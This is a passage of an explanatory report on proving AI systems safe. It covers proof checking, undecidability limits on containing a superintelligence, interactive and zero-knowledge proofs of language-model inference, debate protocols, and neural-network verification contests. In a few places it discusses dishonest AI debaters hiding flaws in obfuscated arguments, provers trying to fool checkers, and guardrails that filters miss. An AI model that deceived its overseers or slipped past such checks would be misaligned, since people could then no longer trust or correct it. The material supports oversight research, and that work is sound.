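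Nobody had proved that the checker they used was correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues rechecked the result with a program they had proved sound. The check took 2,608 days of processor time, or about 62,600 hours, which is longer than the original search, though the computers were different. They first had to spend 871 days converting the proof into a more detailed format that lists which earlier facts to use at each step, and in what order, so the checker doesn't have to look for them. The converted proof filled 389 terabytes.

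The extra detail makes proofs much faster to check. On 280 smaller problems, a fast unverified checker for the new format took 14 minutes in total, while a standard checker took 30 hours for the same proofs in the older format. But another program has to supply the detail, so part of the work moves from checking the proof to preparing it.

The last step of the argument is short enough to do by hand. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825², adding 7,825 to either group would complete a Pythagorean triple. Nearly all the computation went into showing that these four numbers can't be arranged any other way. Heule and colleagues left open whether there is a proof that people could read, or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best one can do.

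The 200-terabyte proof is tiny compared with the number of possible divisions, which has 2,356 digits, because the solver found many shortcuts that ruled out whole families of divisions. The proof of a safety claim about a complicated system could likewise be far shorter than a list of every case and still take about as much computing to check as to find.

### What no checker can do

Four mathematical results limit every method of proof. The best known concerns the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program and input.

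If a program stops, a record of its run certifies that it does. If it runs forever, there may be no proof that it does. Suppose some sound proof system had a proof for every program that runs forever. We could then decide whether any program stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs, since either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program. So whatever sound system a gatekeeper uses, some programs that never stop have no proof of this in that system. Similarly, some programs are safe because they never make a forbidden payment, but the system has no proof that they are safe.

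*Rice's theorem* extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a computer can easily count. The theorem also covers only methods that must give a correct yes or no every time, so it doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that sometimes rejects a safe program.

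Both results depend on programs that can run for an unlimited time. With a time limit, one could in principle run the program on every input for that long, so the question becomes how much computing is necessary. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that computers can solve some problems in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. For example, some problems that a computer can solve in about n³ steps have no shortcut that solves them in n².

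This theorem is about finding an answer without help, and leaves open whether a certificate could make the answer quick to check. A version of it for certificates shows that no sound system of certificates lets a checker confirm, in polynomial time, every true safety claim of the form "no input makes this program, which is n symbols long, do X within 2ⁿ steps". The proof does not rely on the unproved belief that NP and co-NP differ.

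The fourth limit is on the length of proofs. In any consistent proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, no formula for a maximum length allows enough room to prove every provable statement. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that no program can decide this.

One such statement is "this sentence has no proof in this system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and a sound system can't prove a false sentence, so it is true. The system can also prove it by checking every candidate proof below that length and finding that none works, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the assumption that the system is consistent, a short proof is enough. An extra assumption can make a proof enormously shorter, but it also becomes part of the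 trusted base.

These limits rule out any single method that works for every program, but they don't show how often hard cases occur. One place to look is among very small programs, which *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) examines exhaustively. The programs are Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. Among machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps.

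The proof had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines stops. No method works for all Turing machines, but a handful of methods settled all but 13 of these. Most of the methods find an invariant, which is a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. The other 13 machines needed individual proofs. The proof assistant Rocq, then named Coq, can check the whole argument in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

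One of the 13 machines behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. A computer running a billion billion steps a second would need about 10²⁶ years to reach that loop. Checking the proof that the machine never stops takes far less computation.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a six-state machine they nicknamed Antihydra. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. By a statistical argument, the chance of this is less than one in 10²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁴, but in 2025 nobody could prove that it never happens. A gatekeeper would have let the machine through if it accepted a convincing estimate of probability, but not if it demanded a proof.

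Whether a larger machine stops can depend on even harder questions. One machine with 744 states stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but nobody can prove from the axioms that it never stops.

### Is containing a superintelligence impossible?

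Some researchers conclude from these limits that people can't reliably control a very capable AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) define containment as a strategy that stops an AI from acting when its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every program.

The proof reduces the halting problem to deciding whether a program is harmful. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms humans. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore always tell whether T halts on I, and Turing proved that no algorithm can.

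Omohundro has replied to such arguments that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a similar lesson from Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They argue that because no method can test every finished AI model for alignment, the architecture should guarantee that the model is aligned and that it always stops.

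Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted programs, such as train schedulers. But they argue that a superintelligence would be useful only if it could run any program and take in the state of the world, because people would want its help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The reply is right about the mathematics. The theorem depends on the second half of the definition, which requires the strategy to allow every harmless program. Without that requirement, containment is computable, because a gatekeeper could block everything. A gatekeeper that requires proofs does better. Given the program built from T, it would wait for a proof that T never stops and block the program if none came. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones.

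The gatekeeper also doesn't have to predict what the AI will do. In the example of a billion payments, the requests could come from a superintelligence running any program, and the proof would still hold, because it is about the two lines that handle the requests. As long as the AI can't pay in any other way, it can't exceed the budget. The verified software that Moon and Varshney put around an AI agent relies on the same idea.

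Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard containment would be by pointing out that it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state Turing machines halt. Blanchard and colleagues have now settled all of these cases, although nobody had designed the machines to be easy to verify. The six-state machines show that verification can abruptly stop working when programs become only slightly larger, which is a good reason to design programs for verification from the start.

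Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility argument to AI systems that change their own code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next change will preserve a safety property. A gatekeeper can handle this as before, by keeping the old version until it has a proof for the new one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is possible but points out that the system has to stop and wait after each change, and that an AI that must prove its actions safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

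Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems applies to methods that judge a system by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, as testing does. If such a method approves a system whenever the behaviour it has observed is correct, there is always a system that it will approve repeatedly while that system keeps violating the safety property. The theorem does not cover proof checking, which can use the program's text. This is how a short proof about the payment program covers every possible request without trying any of them.

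The remaining objection from Alfonseca and colleagues concerns how much useful work an AI could do if it had to prove that each action was safe. Their proof treats harm as a single instruction in a program, which a gatekeeper could refuse to carry out. Harm outside a computer isn't labeled this way, so a program that limits spending to 2,000 euros will not stop an AI from buying something dangerous for 50 euros.

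## Can a proof show that a long computation was done correctly without repeating it?

A company that has applied a hash function a billion times can hand over every intermediate value, but checking them all takes as long as the original run. According to MIT's lecture notes *the sum-check protocol*, computer scientists do not believe that every computation of T steps has a written proof much shorter than T. They avoid this limit by letting the checker ask questions of whoever ran the computation.

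In an *interactive proof*, the checker sends random challenges to a prover and tests the replies. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim. If the claim is false, any prover has only a small chance of convincing the checker, however much computing power it has, and repeating the protocol can make that chance arbitrarily small.

### A sum of eight terms

Most of these proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*. The prover claims a total for a formula's values over all combinations of 0s and 1s, and the checker checks the claim without doing the addition.

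The formula g(x, y, z) = 2x + xy + 3yz gives a result for each of the eight ways to set x, y and z to 0 or 1, and these results add up to 16. The arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers start again from 0 at 101, but none in this example gets that high.

1. The prover adds up over y and z only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 10x + 3. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 13, add up to 16. It then picks a random number for x, say 7. Since 10x + 3 is 73 at x = 7, the prover must now show that the four terms with x = 7 add up to 73.
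2. The prover adds up over z, with x = 7 and y open, and sends 17y + 28. The values at 0 and 1 are 28 and 45, which add up to 73. The checker picks y = 4, which gives 96.
3. The prover sends the formula with only z open, 12z + 42. The values at 0 and 1 are 42 and 54, which add up to 96. The checker picks z = 3, which gives 78.
4. The checker works out g(7, 4, 3) = 14 + 28 + 36 = 78 by itself and accepts.

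Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 17. The true line, 10x + 3, would fail the first test, so the prover would have to send a different one, such as 11x + 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at x = 0. If the checker picks any other number, the prover must defend another false claim. For example, at x = 7 the false line gives 80, while the four terms add up to 73. The prover has one chance in 101 of escaping detection in each round, or at most 3% in total. With k variables, a prime p in place of 101 and no variable raised to a power above D, the total chance is at most kD/p, which is negligible for a prime near 2¹²⁸.

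Adding eight terms directly takes less work than running the protocol. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the checker needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g.

This also applies to safety claims, such as the developer's claim that none of 2³⁰⁰ possible messages makes a payment program overspend. One can turn the program into a formula that is 1 for each bad message and 0 for each harmless one, with extra variables for the intermediate steps. Summing the formula over all values of its variables gives the number of bad messages, which the developer has to prove is 0. The checker's work is polynomial, even though there may be no short written certificate. But the prover would have to add up at least 2³⁰⁰ terms, which nobody could do.

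### One layer at a time

Interactive proofs from the early 1990s had this drawback even for easy computations. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) gave a protocol in which the prover's work is only polynomial in the size of the computation.

One method treats the computation as a circuit, a network of S gates in d layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before. The values in each layer determine a polynomial called the *low-degree extension*, which equals the gates' values at certain points and also has values at many other points. Two different low-degree polynomials have different values at most of the points, so a single wrong gate changes the polynomial almost everywhere.

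The prover starts with a claim about the value of the output layer's polynomial at one random point. That value is a weighted sum over the gates in the layer, and each gate depends on two gates in the previous layer. The sum-check protocol can therefore reduce the claim to a claim about two points on the previous layer's polynomial, and a short further exchange reduces the two points to one. After d such stages, the claim is about a point on the input layer's polynomial, whose value the checker can compute from the input without the prover's help.

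The checker also has to determine how the gates connect without reading the whole circuit. It can do this if a short program can generate the wiring. Otherwise, it has to read the circuit in advance, which takes as long as running it.

The checker's time grows with the number of layers, so the method saves no time on the billion hashes. Each hash depends on the one before, which gives the circuit at least a billion layers. Neural networks suit the method much better because most of their work is multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), and those multiplications can be done in parallel. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications in the standard way. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, so a sum-check with 12 rounds (2¹² = 4,096) reduces a claim about the whole result to a claim about one point on each original matrix.

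### Proofs that the checker barely reads

A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a written record of a computation, encoded so that any error affects a large part of the text. The checker reads only a few random places but will very probably find even a single error, which checking a sample of the billion hashes would probably miss. But the encoded proof is longer than the computation, and the checker must be sure that the prover can't alter it after learning which places the checker wants to read.

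In 1992, Joe Kilian solved both problems with hash functions. The prover hashes the entries of the proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains. The prover sends this value first, as a *commitment*. When the checker asks for an entry, the prover returns it with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, about 30 for a billion entries, and the checker confirms that they hash to the committed value. Silvio Micali then removed the need for this exchange by using a hash of the prover's own message to choose which entries to check. The result is a *succinct argument*, a short file that anyone can check at any time. Many current systems skip the long encoded proof and combine commitments with the sum-check protocol, as ZKProof (2020) describes.

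In the table, n is the length of the input and T is the number of steps in the computation. The expression poly(x) means at most a fixed power of x, and polylog(x) means at most a fixed power of log x.

| Method | Prover's time | Checker's time | What the prover sends | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check with k variables | About 2ᵏ evaluations | k rounds and one evaluation | k short polynomials | Any prover |
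| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum | poly(S) | n · poly(d, log S) | d · polylog(S) | Any prover |
| Probabilistically checkable proof | poly(T) | n · polylog(T) | poly(T), mostly unread | Any prover that can't change the text |
| Succinct argument (Kilian, Micali) | poly(T) | n · polylog(T) | polylog(T) | Provers with limited computing power |

A succinct argument works for the billion hashes because the checker's time depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, T, and not on the number of layers. Going from a billion steps to a trillion raises the base-2 logarithm only from about 30 to 40.

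But a succinct argument gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof, because a prover that could find two different texts with the same hash could change its proof after learning the questions. Micali's version also needs a hash function that behaves as if it were random, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it "highly questionable" whether any actual function can fully do this. The trusted base must therefore include assumptions that certain problems are too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so there is no public reason to think that succinct arguments are affected. The difference still matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because an interactive proof stays sound even against a superintelligent AI, while a succinct argument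 does so only if the AI can't break the cryptography.

### What it costs for language models

According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), general-purpose systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long to produce a succinct argument as the computation itself takes. Systems built for neural networks have less overhead. Their main parts, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), are sum-check for the matrix multiplications, tables of permitted input and output pairs for the other functions, and a commitment to the model's billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Most of these systems are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning the proof reveals only that the claim is true, so a company can keep its parameters secret.

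In 2025, proofs for useful models still took far too long to generate. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or piece of a word) from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For the 13-billion-parameter version, another system, zkLLM, would have taken about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for the commitments.

One large saving came from proving a whole reply at once. A model must write its tokens in order, but once the text exists, a single pass can recompute every step, because each token depends only on earlier ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, used this to prove that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced a 512-token text. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, likewise certify the finished text without encoding how it was generated.

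Two companies have since reported results for much larger models. In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable published figures that noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Users could then detect whether a routing service had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the reply. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives its speed, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead, which is the proving time divided by the time of a plain run. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

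| System | Source | Model and parameters | Proving time | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB proof; 2.36 seconds to check |
| zkAgent | Wang and colleagues | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 0.40 seconds per token | 0.42 seconds to check |
| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 0.34 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds to check |
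| Attestable | noze | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB proof; 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check |
| FlashProve | Razzaq; Pogorelec | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.009 seconds per token | 70 to 95 times a plain run |

The rows come from different machines, so they don't measure progress precisely. Attestable and FlashProve each used one H100, a data-centre GPU. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its computation is easier to prove than its size suggests. Attestable's figures deserve the most caution, because noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test. Attestable also rounds the numbers in its matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so its proof covers a slightly altered version of the model.

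The measured overhead of a proof depends on the baseline and on which steps are included. *Sable* (2026), another system for proving that a language model's output was computed correctly, divides the proving time by the time its own software takes to run the same computation without a proof. It leaves out the time spent committing to the model's parameters, because a provider does this only once per model.

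For long texts, checking a proof now takes far less computation than running the model. A model with 31 billion parameters does roughly a quadrillion operations to process 16,000 tokens, while Attestable's checker takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. For short texts, checking may not be faster, because a modern GPU can usually process a short text with a 7-billion-parameter model in well under the 2.36 seconds that zkLLM's check takes. Unlike running the model, however, checking doesn't require access to its parameters.

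Proving and checking together always take more computation than a plain run. If the overhead is a factor of 80, a proof reduces total computation only when more than about 80 people would otherwise have repeated the run. The proof is therefore mainly useful to people who can't repeat it, usually because the parameters are secret. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated this kind of proof as needing more research before anyone could use it with the largest models, because the overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. FlashProve has reduced the overhead, but few customers would pay 70 times the price for every reply.

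A provider could instead commit to all its replies and prove only those that an auditor picks afterwards. Proving 1% of them would add roughly 70 to 95% to the provider's computing. If the provider had substituted another model in one reply out of 20, an auditor who picked 100 replies at random would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. Sampling replies works against routine cheating but would probably miss a single harmful reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes sampling within the computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.44 milliseconds, but a change that doesn't affect the chosen path can go unnoticed.

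### Proving that a safety check ran

A proof of this kind shows that a particular model produced a particular output. It would be just as valid if the output were instructions for making a weapon. The commitment identifies the model by its parameters but contains no information about whether those parameters make it safe.

A provider can add a safety check to the computation and prove that this ran too. For a request x, it would prove that it knows parameters w and a certificate c such that

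commit(w) = h, model(w, x) = a and check(a, c) = accept

Here h is the published commitment and a is the proposed action. Everyone else sees h, x, a and a short proof, but not w or c. This would address Ammann's concerns about which system a proof covers and about keeping that system's workings secret.

The value of the combined proof depends on the check. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) demonstrates the idea with a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's output. The agent's developer can prove, with only a modest delay, that a named open-source guardrail ran, but the paper warns developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. Guardrails are often neural networks themselves and make mistakes. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined three that its researchers had trained to recognise toxic text. The researchers marked out regions that the guardrail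 should classify entirely as harmful, and calculated whether any point in a region fell below the threshold for that classification. In all three guardrails, every region they tried contained such a point. Some of these points may not correspond to any real text, but a proof that such a guardrail ran still shows only that the output passed an imperfect filter.

The check could instead be a gatekeeper's proof checker, with c as the safety proof. Acceptance would then mean that the obligation is true, provided the checker is sound and the cryptography is secure. The recipient wouldn't have to download the safety proof, which would help with proofs as large as the 200-terabyte one. But producing the cryptographic proof would be slow. At the overhead *Jolt Atlas* gives for general-purpose systems, a check that normally takes one millisecond would need between two and 17 minutes. The 28-minute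 check of the Riemann hypothesis proof would need at least five years on the same machine. Specialised systems could reduce this overhead, as they have for neural networks. Trusted hardware can certify a program's run with much less overhead, but the recipient has to trust the manufacturer.

A correctly executed check can also approve the wrong hotel if the agent has false information, such as a wrong rating. Wang and colleagues partly address this by also proving that each tool result in an agent's record came from a genuine run of the tool. This rules out invented results but not errors in what the tool returns. For one session with a coding assistant, the whole proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

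### Models that prove their answers

Other researchers want AI systems to prove that their answers are correct, rather than that they ran a particular program. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum introduced *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then convince a fixed checker that the answer is correct through an interactive proof. Suppose a model gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It can support this answer with three equations: 84 = 6 × 14, 30 = 6 × 5 and 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The first two show that 6 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number dividing both must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger.

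*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that soundness holds in the standard sense, for every question and every model, including a dishonest one. The guarantee that the model can convince the checker of a correct answer is weaker, because it holds only on average over some range of questions and depends on training. A poorly trained model will often fail to prove a correct answer, but it can't easily prove a wrong one. The method also requires a task that already has an interactive proof, so somebody must have defined mathematically what a correct answer is.

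Many tasks have no such definition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract written by an AI, where only a human expert can judge whether each passage is right. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol doesn't help because nobody can write the expert's judgement as a circuit. Theorists model the expert as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can see, and try to consult it as little as possible.

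One approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose one system claims that all 10,000 passages of a contract are correct. If its opponent can point to a bad passage, the judge need only read that one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, extended this to any polynomial-time computation that consults human judgement. They proved that a constant number of questions to the human is enough, however long the computation, and that the debaters need only polynomial time. The result requires the debaters to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. Chen and colleagues add that debate depends on the two systems being equally able and on one of them being truthful.

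Equal ability may not be enough, because a dishonest debater can present an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge where the flaw is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules so that one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to name the flawed step. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in these estimates don't overturn it.

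Chen and colleagues use a single prover instead of two debaters. No interactive proof with a single prover can save work for every computation that uses an oracle, because the result may depend on every answer the oracle gives. They therefore assume that the result stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers change. Under cryptographic assumptions, a checker can then consult the oracle on the order of 1/ε times. If a verdict on 10,000 passages would stay the same even with 1% of the judgements wrong, the expert needs to make on the order of 100 judgements. Asking several experts about each passage can make a verdict more robust against their mistakes, but it doesn't help with a contract in which one bad clause would ruin the client, or a series of actions in which one does irreversible harm.

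## How are properties of neural networks proved, and how large can the network be?

A proof about a neural network usually shows that, for every input in some region, the output stays in a safe set. For example, the region might be every position within a metre of an obstacle, and the safe set might be every steering command that turns away from it.

The most widely studied property is *local robustness*. Suppose a network correctly recognises a photo as a stop sign. It is locally robust around that photo if it gives the same answer for every image whose colour values each differ from the photo's by at most ε. If colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, an ε of 2/255 lets each value move up or down by at most two steps, which gives it up to five options. Even a tiny photo with 3,072 colour values then has up to 5³⁰⁷² variants, too many to test.

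Robustness matters because attackers can often change a network's answer by altering the input in ways that people don't notice. It is also easy to specify, because the answer only has to stay the same under such alterations. This doesn't require defining the objects the network recognizes, such as stop signs.

### A network with two neurons

Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple function such as *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with two ReLU neurons,

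y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Here y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to derive this from the network's parts.

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which computes a lowest and highest possible value for each neuron. Suppose y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the computed upper bound on y is 2. This bound is sound but loose, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two terms can't both be 1 at once. Such errors build up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of the tighter bounds in their test networks with intervals. The final bounds moved by up to 6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

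*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If the number entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU's graph stays below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the example, this gives

relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add the two, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1. The CROWN algorithm does this for large networks by working backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has a bound in terms of the input.

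For a lower bound, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, but the slope affects how tight the bound is. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, we get y ≥ x, which shows only that y is at least −1. With slope 0 for both, we get the correct answer, y ≥ 0. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the region, bound each piece, and split again wherever the bound fails. This method is called *branch and bound*. For example, the verifier can split at x = 0. When x is at least 0, relu(−x) is exactly 0, so even intervals show that y is at most 1. The same bound holds when x is at most 0. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the field's main competition every year from 2021 to 2024, combines all of these methods. It splits on whether a neuron's input is positive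 or negative, and uses a GPU to compute bounds for thousands of pieces at once.

Linear relaxation alone is *incomplete*, meaning it may fail to prove a true claim. Branch and bound is *complete*, because with enough time it either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. But every split can double the number of pieces, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces.

### Aircraft that must not collide

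In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and proved that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network breaks a given property is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Suppose a, b and c must each be 0 or 1, and one condition is "a or b or not c". The neuron relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so we add the term a − relu(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1, and similar terms for b and c. The sum of the terms for every condition and variable is zero for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the sum stays above zero could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

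As with the payment program that reads a 300-bit message, a counterexample is a short certificate that a network is unsafe, but some safe networks probably have no equally short certificate of safety.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. This version consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible instructions. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Some properties originally took days to check, and some checks never finished.

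The same 186 checks are now part of an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

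In 2025, the contest had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, it had 13 programs and 30 sets, and α,β-CROWN won again. Running on a rented machine with one GPU, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

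The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of these sets. "Inputs that vary" is how many input values can change within the region, and the time limits are averages per problem.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
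| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Some of those properties let only one pixel change, and such a small region of inputs leaves most neurons with only one possible state. In another set of problems, the region covers the images a robot's camera would see if it moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of those 100 problems, but the results give no guarantee if the camera moves further.

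Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, a new program, did so 955 times, which its author attributes to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. SobolBox, which had two wrong answers, searches for inputs that violate a property and often reports the property as proved when it finds none. Its author acknowledges that this is unsound.

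Other errors may have gone unnoticed. When two programs disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a working counterexample, so a false claim of proof goes undetected if no program finds one. Two sets of problems address this with networks for which the designers know some or all of the answers in advance, including networks built from logic puzzles like the one above. The winner's single error was on a set with hidden counterexamples.

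These programs therefore don't yet offer the kind of proof Tegmark and Omohundro want, one that a small checker can confirm. When a verifier reports "proved", the user has to trust its code, which may run to tens of thousands of lines. This is especially clear with Vibecheck, the program that came second, because an AI wrote it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it with Claude Code in two months, and it settled 3,108 problems without a known error. If it also produced certificates, nobody would need to trust the AI or its code.

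Ladner and colleagues want to require such certificates eventually. A certificate could list the final pieces and the slopes that prove each piece safe. The checker would then skip the search for good splits and slopes, but it would still have to compute a bound for every piece. For a proof with millions of pieces, checking could take a large share of the time it took to find the proof, as it did for the Pythagorean triples.

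### The largest transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than older networks because their *attention* layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. In an ordinary layer, one of the two numbers is a fixed weight.

If q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k between k₁ and k₂, then (q − q₁)(k₂ − k) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear upper bound:

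qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂

Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. The upper bound on their product becomes q − k + 1, which is exact when both are 1. But when q is 1 and k is −1, it gives 3 although the true product is −1. A second bound, k − q + 1, is exact there but too high when q is −1 and k is 1. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two bounds and describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". They tested ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found tighter bounds, which helped more as networks got deeper.

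The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers. Their designers simplified them to make verification possible, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But the designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so an unsound program could score well, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The competition also includes a set of image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

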